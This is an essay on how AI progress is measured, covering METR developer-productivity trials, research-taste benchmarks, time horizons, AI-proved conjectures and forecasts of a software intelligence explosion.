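Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post about the trials, points out that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. The slowdown result is now out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025. The developers' mistake is still relevant because it shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool is making them faster or slower. Surveys that ask researchers how much AI has sped them up are open to the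 same error.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR 2026). AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval: a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (interval: a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR called the data very weak evidence about how much AI's effect had grown, though some people reported the 18% as its new finding.

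Many developers were reluctant to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruiting harder. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

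Leaving out even one such task can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and 5% less with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total time from 38 hours to about 19, which doubles the developer's speed. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial shows a saving of only 5%. METR thinks the problem affects only a minority of tasks, which limits the bias, but those tasks can account for most of the time saved.

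TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for larger effects within the tasks that developers did submit. The speed-up was 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time. The highest estimate for any single developer was 25%. The data show no sign that anyone worked several times faster, but the people and tasks most likely to show such a gain were missing from the experiment.

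Even a perfect sample would have left some difficulties. Some developers worked on other things while an AI agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. Some produced work of different quality with AI, for example with more or fewer tests. Others had switched to kinds of task that suited AI. A trial that compares times on the same tasks can't capture that change, and Luu raised the same objection to Brooks.

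METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, avoids the recruiting problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster, a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). With Fable 5, participants took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight:

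speed-up = 8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

This is a compute-equivalent gain with hours of human work in place of computing operations, and it has the same limitations. It also compares two AI models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. METR got a clear ratio partly by choosing a task measured by running time. The participants didn't have to decide whether a faster script was worth having, which may be the harder part of real research.

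### Two tests of research taste

Research taste is skill in choosing questions, experiments and ideas worth pursuing. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) describes it as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who chooses the right experiments learns more from the same amount of computing. If one researcher needs ten training runs to learn what another learns from four, the second researcher's better taste lets them learn 2.5 times as much per run.

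Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this factor in *TasteVal*, a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks. The person or model taking the test designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments, so programming skill shouldn't affect the result. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Matches Best Human Baseline Using About 43% of Resources* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human result with about 43% of the experimental resources, which makes it 2.3 times as efficient. The comparison is demanding because Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best attempt on each task. They also found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

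Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested an earlier step, the choice between research proposals before anyone has run an experiment. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. A model gets a pair right if it picks the proposal that researcher scored higher.

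Before discussing the proposals, the researchers themselves agreed about which of two was better only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% on judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out where the disagreements came from. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which is easy to fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and experiments could settle many of those. But 21% came from differences in how researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty, which experiments could not settle.

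On the 92 selected pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the recorded choice 77% of the time. A more common measure of agreement gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures cover only choices that at least one expert found clear, so they overstate how often experts agree about proposals in general.

Fable 5 scored 60%, the highest of 19 models. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, and the luckiest of 19 models could come close to that score by guessing. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it scored the proposals one at a time, which is some evidence of real skill. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, but only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. On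 those 18 pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that followed the prompt more closely, although they were told not to focus on this. Part of the gap between Fable 5 and the experts may therefore come from a particular bias that developers could correct.

Newer models haven't closed the gap so far. Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. One new model scored below chance, and two others scored near chance.

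A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the comparison was unfair because the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements and the models couldn't. A co-author agreed with this description but thought that giving a model more time to reason was a more principled way to let it improve its answers. The objection is reasonable, because the 77% describes experts after a procedure that Baig and colleagues designed to make them agree, and experts working alone did little better than chance on the wider set of proposals.

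TasteVal and TASTE can give conflicting results because they test different skills. A researcher or model that chooses a poor experiment in TasteVal sees a disappointing result and can try something else, so a bad guess wastes some compute without necessarily spoiling the outcome. TASTE allows one choice and gives no feedback. Models may well be good at learning from experiments but poor at guessing which line of research will succeed, especially since training on problems with checkable answers mostly exercises the first skill.

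The two tests also define success differently. TasteVal must have some way of scoring results, or nobody could say when Opus 5.5 had matched the best human. The correct answers in TASTE are experts' opinions, so a model can lose the point for preferring the proposal that would have led to a better discovery. A score below chance could mean that a model has consistent preferences that differ from the experts'. Carrying out both proposals in each pair could show who was right, but the results would often be hard to compare, and somebody would again have to judge which mattered more.

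### Checkable and open-ended tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, METR's best-known measure of AI progress. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks and see which ones a model can do. If the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours. Because the result is in hours, it is much easier to interpret than points on an index.

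However, the estimated rate of growth depends on which tasks are in the set. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. This lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised the one for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models hadn't changed. Counting only from 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Tasks of eight hours or more matter most for the newest models, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 in the set and estimated the times for the rest.

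Time horizons differ even more between kinds of work. METR (2026) found that they were similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

On November 20, 2026, METR updated its time horizon plot with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that progress on checkable tasks remained exponential and gives the doubling time in the earlier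 plot as four months.

The open-ended results were weaker. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In September, METR (2026) had already tested Opus 5.5 on both kinds of task, using a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments that experts had rated.

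Models also improved on the open-ended tasks. A year earlier, they had been "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, but presumably a design can meet a minimum standard and still not help people who already have better ones. Nobody can tell whether the improvement is as fast as the improvement in coding, because two verbal grades don't give a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

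Like loss and benchmark scores, time horizons also may not measure improvement in equal steps. An hour is a fixed unit, but going from one hour to two may take a much smaller or much larger improvement than going from 100 to 200. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size.

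Real research combines checkable and open-ended work, and AI time horizons on work inside AI companies are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own work with METR-style horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Converting ECI scores into hours may account for some of the gap. If taken at face value, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The lag would stay at 20 months if both horizons grew at that rate, but Naam finds that the gap is widening.

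People disagree about why measured progress is slower on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the gap, because it suits checkable problems. But experts can also disagree more about answers that are hard to check, as the first scores in TASTE showed, so noisier measurement could explain part of the gap too.

### Does a proof measure understanding?

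If solving problems is a good measure of conceptual progress in any field, it should be in mathematics. The problems are precise, many are decades old, and a computer can check a fully formal proof line by line.

By that measure, 2026 was an extraordinary year. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that a formal version in Lean followed a day later. In November researchers proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI. The same month Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question had been open since the late 1970s. The result means that no method can compute the permanent, a quantity defined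 for square tables of numbers, using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the table's size.

Some leading mathematicians object to using such results as a yardstick. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they described solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding, and said that AI companies harm mathematics by racing to solve famous problems as a benchmark.

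Their argument depends on what people usually gain from working on a problem. Suppose a mathematician spends ten years proving a conjecture and develops a theory that later settles twenty others, while an AI system proves the same conjecture in a day using a long calculation that helps with nothing else. A proof checker would accept both proofs. As long as only people proved theorems, and needed new concepts to do it, a solved problem was decent evidence of a new concept. It is weaker evidence if a system can search through far more known techniques than a person could.

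One can reply that a checked proof is still the clearest measure available. People stated these problems long before today's AI systems existed, so nobody could have designed them to suit those systems, and a model can't have memorized a proof that didn't exist. The checker also applies the same standard to every proof, whoever wrote it, while there is no such test for understanding. Experts' first judgements of research proposals barely agreed, and programmers who thought they were working faster were actually slower, so a mathematician's sense of having understood something may be unreliable too.

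Understanding can also come after a proof. The startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which is about the limits of quantum computers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have since gone through the proof and understood it. Proofs that rule something out can be useful in the same way, as the limit on matrix multiplication was when it showed researchers that they should stop looking for a smaller exponent.

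This reply is strong on correctness but much weaker on how *much* progress a proof represents, because a checker shows only whether the proof is correct. Counting proofs doesn't solve the problem. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, Retraction Watch, 2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Unlike the list of speedrun records, this figure includes the failures, but it counts a minor question the same as a famous one and partial progress the same as a full solution.

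Giving the problems different weights requires expert judgement again. In *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) called the result, for now, the year's most important in computational complexity, a judgement that no proof checker could make. Checking a proof also doesn't measure the value of the question it answers. Before anyone could prove that VP and VNP differ, somebody had to define them and see that the difference was worth asking about. That work was also conceptual progress, although in the late 1970s there was no theorem to show for it.

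## How the measurement problem affects forecasts of AI self-improvement

Forecasters need a number for conceptual progress to predict whether AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate, but there is not yet a way to measure the value of contributions such as a good definition. Most use software efficiency, the useful work an AI system does per unit of computation, as a proxy for all conceptual progress. They then ask whether efficiency would grow fast enough to make up for research getting harder.

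### How the loop speeds up or dies out

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows down, because the two researchers need 3 months to write the next 6 papers and the four researchers after that need 4.5 months to write 18. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and an endless series of them would take 8 months in total.

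The general version needs two quantities. Let S be software efficiency and E the research effort that has accumulated so far. With suitable units, S = Eʳ, which means that 1% more accumulated effort raises efficiency by r%. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effort added each month is proportional to the number of AI researchers the chips can run, and so to S:

dE/dt = S = Eʳ

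growth rate of E = Eʳ⁻¹

As effort accumulates, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, falls if r is below 1, and stays constant if r is exactly 1, which makes growth exponential. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the toy example, r is about 0.63 in the case that slows down and 1.71 in the case that speeds up.

Nobody has yet watched AI do all the research, so forecasters estimate r from the record of human research:

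r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Both rates are in log units, so a threefold yearly gain counts as ln 3, or 1.1. (If effort has grown exponentially for long enough, accumulated effort and yearly effort grow at the same rate, so either will do.)

The model assumes that AI systems do every part of the research, that twice as many copies do twice as much of it, that the returns human researchers got in the past also hold for AI, and that r never changes. It also assumes that nobody has to wait for chips to run an experiment or for a new model to finish training. The assumption about r can't hold forever, because r has to fall as software approaches its limits, but nobody knows where those limits are. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode, James Tillman discusses but doubts an estimate that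 an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

A loop that dies out can still be fast at first. Forethought works through a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the five doublings together give a roughly 30-fold improvement in a little under a year.

### From measurement error to opposite forecasts

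Gundlach and colleagues estimated from the prices of open-weight models that the efficiency of running AI improves 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Suppose that research effort triples each year. Then

r = ln 3.22 / ln 3 = 1.17 / 1.10 ≈ 1.06

The ends of the interval give an r of about 0.4 and about 1.7. If the first doubling takes a month, an r of 0.4 means that the second takes about three months and the third almost nine. With an r of 1.7, the model reaches infinite efficiency in about four months. With the central estimate, each doubling is about 4% shorter than the last, and the model reaches infinite efficiency in two years. The error in this one measurement is large enough to allow either slowing or accelerating progress, even if everything else in the model is exactly right.

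Other published figures for software progress spread the results further. The table keeps the assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Measure of software progress | Gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Inference prices, all open-weight models | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| Byrnes's guess for learning algorithms alone | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| Eight-month halving time for training compute | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| Inference prices, best-value open-weight models | 3.2 | 1.06 |
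| Rosetta Stone estimate | 6 | 1.63 |
| Ho's best guess, including later training | 10 | 2.10 |
| Scher's estimate of catch-up progress | 20 | 2.73 |

Some of these figures, such as those for catch-up progress, don't belong in the model, because the leading system in a self-improvement loop can't make that kind of progress. But the choice among the remaining figures is still enough to determine the forecast.

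More precise measurement might not be enough either. Epoch AI's interval for the growth of hardware price-performance runs from about 77% to 127% of its central estimate in log units. If we knew software progress that precisely, r in the worked example could still lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1.35. Measurement that precise would show whether r is above or below 1 only if the true value were well away from 1.

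Research effort is hard to measure too. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI measures it by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. With the 3.22-fold gain, that would make r about 1.4. If effort also includes computing power for experiments, with two thirds of the weight, it grows about 3.2-fold a year and r is about 1.0. Using research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grew only about 23% a year, would make r about 5.6.

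Which people to count depends on whose work produced the gains. A company's staff list leaves out the academics and rivals whose ideas the company uses, while a count of the whole sector includes many people whose work never reaches a leading model. The data also start at different times, the price data in April 2024 and the staff data in late 2022.

### Estimates from other fields

Forethought collected Epoch AI's estimates of r for several kinds of software. Epoch AI had measured effort by the number of researchers in each field. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The others were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for SAT solvers. Forethought concluded that r is probably above 1, and that automating AI research would therefore probably make progress accelerate.

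Linear programming shows how such averages can mislead. The standard algorithms improved enormously up to 2004 and then hardly at all, so a single value of 1.1 describes neither period. An AI system that took over the research in 2004 would have had a much lower r than the record suggested.

For language models, Forethought assumed that efficiency in both training and running models doubles every 6 months, a fourfold gain per year. It chose 6 months as the midpoint of two estimates. One study found that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, and an informal analysis of prices suggested that the efficiency of running models doubled about every 4 months, though the second figure also reflected cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. In the worked example, shortening the doubling time from 8 months to 6 raises r from 0.94 to 1.26.

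Tadepalli compares these and later estimates. Their central values lie between 0.8 and 4, and most of the ranges include 1. The clearest exception is an estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Chess has the lowest central value and a fairly narrow range, 0.53 to 1.12, perhaps because chess programs have had a common score for decades.

### Gains that depend on larger training runs

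The formula for r attributes all measured software progress to research. But the retraining experiments showed that some ideas, such as the Transformer, become more valuable as training runs grow. On fixed hardware, that source of progress would stop. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that this makes published values of r too high, but argues that the way AI companies measure progress keeps the error small.

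Davidson's made-up numbers show where the error comes from. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It then works out that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model. The usual calculation gives

10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

To imitate fixed hardware, the company would instead train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations. The 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match this smaller model, so the gain is 2.5-fold. The remaining factor of 1.3 came from using the new methods at a larger scale.

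The error is modest because only a year passes between the two models and compute triples. It would be much larger if the company compared its latest methods with decade-old ones. In another of Davidson's examples, mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ operations and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵, so someone who measures the gain long after the method's discovery credits researchers with an improvement that came mostly from chips. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress over short intervals, and that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like the one above.

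A modest error can still matter when r is close to 1. If research effort triples each year, lowering the estimate of annual software progress from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers r from 1.10 to 0.83, so the self-improvement loop dies out instead of speeding up. If the usual calculation gave tenfold progress, the same proportional reduction in r would lower it from 2.1 to about 1.6, and the forecast would stay the same. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on software progress being fairly fast as well as on the error being small.

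Ho thinks the error could be large. Nearly all published estimates ignore scale dependence and rely on data in which training compute grew enormously. In Forethought's calculation, the doubling time for efficiency rose from about 7 months to about 13 when compute was held fixed. A correction that large would reduce r from 1.06 to about 0.57.

Ho also thinks that older estimates of r assumed too slow a rate of software progress, threefold a year when it may be closer to tenfold. Ho expects that correcting this would raise r several-fold, but in the simple model r would only about double, since ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. Weighing both corrections, Ho now considers a software-driven explosion less likely than before, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year at about 15%.

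The two sides disagree partly because they have different measurements in mind. Davidson describes what a company could calculate from its own recent models, while Ho describes what outsiders have calculated from public ones. Davidson asks companies to publish the results of training new methods at the previous year's scale. Until they do, outsiders can't check the guess about how companies measure progress.

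*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives a more pessimistic reading of the history, arguing that ideas needing large amounts of compute have supplied perhaps 99% of all efficiency gains. This rough figure comes mostly from the Transformer and its descendants. The ideas that helped DeepSeek-V3 most also work best at large scale, even though its final training run took only 2.8 million hours on restricted chips, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful ones for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Those ideas might therefore have looked unpromising to a team with only a small machine.

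Forethought points out that scale dependence could also make an explosion *more* likely. If larger training runs keep making new ideas worthwhile, AI systems that take over research when runs reach 10³² operations might find many good ideas that were unusable at 10²⁷. Past values of r would then be a poor guide to what those systems could do. This argument is hard to test before somebody builds the larger machines, but it weakens any confident downward correction.

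The 3.22-fold figure may also reflect increases in training compute, because developers can lower the cost of running a model by spending more on training it. Tadepalli cites an estimate that one to two orders of magnitude more training compute can reduce running costs by about one order of magnitude. If developers of cheap models had raised their training compute 4.5-fold a year, as developers of leading models have, this trade-off alone could have cut running costs 2.1- to 4.5-fold a year, enough to account for the entire 3.22-fold figure. Nobody has shown that they did, and the trade-off can't continue indefinitely, but Gundlach and colleagues corrected only for hardware and competition.

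### Whether research would run out of chips

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the number of chips is fixed in the self-improvement loop. The simple model treats researchers as the only input to research.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, inputs work only in fixed proportions, as with taxis and drivers, where extra drivers achieve nothing without extra taxis. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Tadepalli reports two estimates that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made in 2025 for researchers and computing power. When they counted all the compute used for research, they got 2.58, which would mean that plentiful AI researchers could overcome a shortage of chips. When they counted only experiments close to the size of the leading models, they got −0.10. An elasticity can't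 be negative, and the standard error was 0.18, so this result is effectively zero.

An elasticity of exactly 1 lies between these results and makes the arithmetic easy. Give computing power two thirds of the weight in research effort, roughly its share of research spending, and researchers one third. With the chips fixed,

research effort ∝ S^(1/3)

Eight times as many AI researchers would only double the research effort. In that case, progress accelerates only if r is above 3, and no value of r in the table is that high.

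Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers, both inputs double, and the condition goes back to r above 1. This reply works only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that use less and less compute. If they have to test each idea close to the size of the latest model, a fixed stock of chips can run only a few experiments at a time, however good the algorithms are. Whitfill and Wu's estimates differ over the same point, so the dispute depends on what counts as an informative experiment.

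Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though the world can do fewer training runs at the largest scale. Josephson calls this a fair point but says the meaning of "small" has changed. A small experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100 chips, more than most independent researchers can get. If promising ideas can be identified only at that size, today's smaller experiments are a poor guide to what a company could learn if its supply of chips never grew.

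People who train large models give some support to Josephson. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Ho adds that reinforcement learning for reasoning would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. Researchers could have had the idea then, but would have had no way to tell that it was good.

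There is little direct evidence of what happens when research labour grows much faster than computing power. The closest thing to a test is METR's estimate for Anthropic. But Davidson notes that a twofold speed-up can't rule out moderate bottlenecks, which would appear only when research moved several times faster than today. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

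Training time is a separate obstacle. If a new model takes three months to train, its successors can't arrive every few weeks. Forethought suggests that developers could use efficiency gains to shorten training runs, since a method that halves the computation lets the same chips finish in half the time. But a company that uses the whole gain for speed only gets an equally good model sooner. To make models better and also train them faster, it has to divide the gain between the two, so the loop would be slower than the simple model predicts.

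### Doing old tasks cheaply and doing new ones

Even an exact value of r would only describe AI systems doing the same work with less computation, and the important change might be that they can do work they couldn't do before. Forethought thinks that new capabilities have mattered much more than efficiency. Its example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3.5 to hold a helpful conversation and giving it a simple interface. Nobody can say how many doublings of efficiency that was equal to. Forethought's solution is to count a new capability as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's cognitive output as doubling efficiency would. This completes the definition of r, but applying it still requires a way to measure cognitive output.

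On this view, counting only efficiency underestimates r, and including capabilities raises the estimated chance of an explosion. Tadepalli disagrees. In the simple model, enough copies of a weak researcher equal a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and splits AI progress into two parts that can't replace each other. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much of that work a given amount of computing power produces.

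The slower of efficiency growth and capability growth limits how fast AI can improve itself. If only efficiency grows, AI does its share of the tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to do theirs. If only capability grows, AI can do nearly everything, but a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and progress keeps accelerating only if both values are above 1.

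Tadepalli estimates the efficiency part in the usual way, but the share of tasks that AI can do is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon. He then uses the times people needed for METR's test tasks to estimate how research work is spread over short and long tasks. On that basis, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to training compute, which stays fixed in the loop.

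| | Central estimate of r | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The simulations draw each uncertain input at random from a plausible range. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since other reasonable ranges would change that figure. The more useful finding is that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

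The efficiency estimate is a weighted average of four figures. One of them, about 9% a year, counts only those gains in the retraining experiments that Tadepalli treats as independent of scale. Used alone, it would give an r of about 0.1. Averaging only the other three would raise r from 1.07 to about 1.26. Including the low figure is reasonable given the dispute over scale, but averaging such different figures is a compromise between theories of what progress consists of.

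The capability estimate is less reliable than it looks. It rests on METR's time horizons, which grow fastest on tasks that a computer can check. It also depends heavily on how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer, a rate estimated from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Using tasks above one hour instead would lower that rate from 1.31 to 0.52 and the central capability estimate to about 1.4. If open-ended research is less like the test tasks than Tadepalli assumes, capability could be the bottleneck.

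The model also omits two factors that other forecasts emphasize. It sets no limit on chips for experiments, and it treats an AI with better research taste than any human only as more efficient at choosing experiments. But the efficiency figures come from the cost of reaching fixed benchmark scores, so they would barely reflect an improvement in research taste.

Gains in capability may also require more computation per task. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among the best-value models, scores on hard science questions improved about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held constant. The rest of the improvement accompanied higher spending per answer. The effect was smaller for mathematics and software engineering. A company with growing revenue can pay for longer answers, but if the supply of chips is fixed and each AI researcher uses ten times as much computation per task,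 only a tenth as many can run at once.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is the best-known forecast to quantify algorithmic progress. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes it, Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does and how much it would take to train a neural network that does the same amount. The result was enormous, so she reduced it for each future year to account for better algorithms. Her forecast was the date when somebody could afford the training run, with a median around 2050.

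Ho cites Scott Alexander's argument that Cotra's original forecast may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. Alexander's review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, divides growth in effective compute into spending, the price of computing, the length of training runs, and algorithms. It reports that Cotra and Davidson, who later built a related model, both underestimated total growth. According to Ho, Cotra has since moved the forecast earlier, probably to the 2030s.

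A small difference in the rate for algorithms can move such a forecast by years. Suppose a transformative system needs a trillion times more effective compute than developers have today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses annual growth rates of 4.5-fold for training compute, threefold for algorithms and threefold for improvements after initial training. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve only 1.3-fold, the trillion-fold increase takes about 16 years. If algorithms improve threefold, it takes about 11 years, and including the post-training improvements reduces that to about 7.5. The rate for post-training improvements comes from an informal estimate by Anthropic, so the 7.5-year forecast partly depends on a number with no published derivation.

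According to Ho, Cotra adjusted the estimated rate of progress downwards partly because researchers measure progress on the tasks that are easiest to measure, and developers may improve faster on those than on everything else. This bias is real, but Cotra seems to have overcorrected for it. That judgment depends on later estimates of software progress, which combine better algorithms with better data. If Byrnes is right that learning algorithms improved only about 30% a year, Cotra's main mistake may have been to leave out other kinds of software progress.

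Yudkowsky made the opposite mistake in his debate with Hanson, expecting too much from ideas and too little from hardware. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the predictions that can now be checked. Yudkowsky thought that a mind about as intelligent as a human's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, and maybe on one from 1996. Hanson argued that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously, and he credited most of the big successes of the time to a better ability to combine many small contributions. The review sides with Hanson. It notes that AlexNet's makers used graphics processors to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have, and that the compute used for machine learning doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020.

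That history is strong evidence about how people found capable AI, but weaker evidence about the minimum hardware such AI needs. Yudkowsky's claim about desktops was about what the best possible program could do, and nobody has found such a program or shown that none exists. The history also favors hardware less once the retraining experiments are included, because much of the benefit of larger machines came from running the Transformer on them.

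Both men made mistakes about which ideas would work. Hanson thought well of Cyc, the hand-built store of everyday knowledge, which Yudkowsky correctly dismissed. But Yudkowsky expected AI designs to remain so different that an improvement to one would seldom help another, whereas most developers settled on the Transformer and now constantly borrow one another's improvements. The review puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, but says other weightings could produce a tie or a clear win for him. Even an accurate growth rate for software would not have helped either man avoid these mistakes.

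More recent forecasts, covering a single year, did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the result was 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and was 20 percentage points too low.

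These errors are hard to assign to hardware or to ideas, because a benchmark score reflects both. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%. It was one of the first reasoning models, so a new way of training accounts for much of the gain, but such models also use far more computation per answer.

Predictions about conceptual work are also harder to mark as right or wrong. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster looks back at predictions from mid-January. By early March, the prediction for time horizons on software tasks already seemed clearly too low. Another prediction was that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. After AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems, the forecaster decided that this prediction had failed too, but on a closer look found the result more ambiguous.
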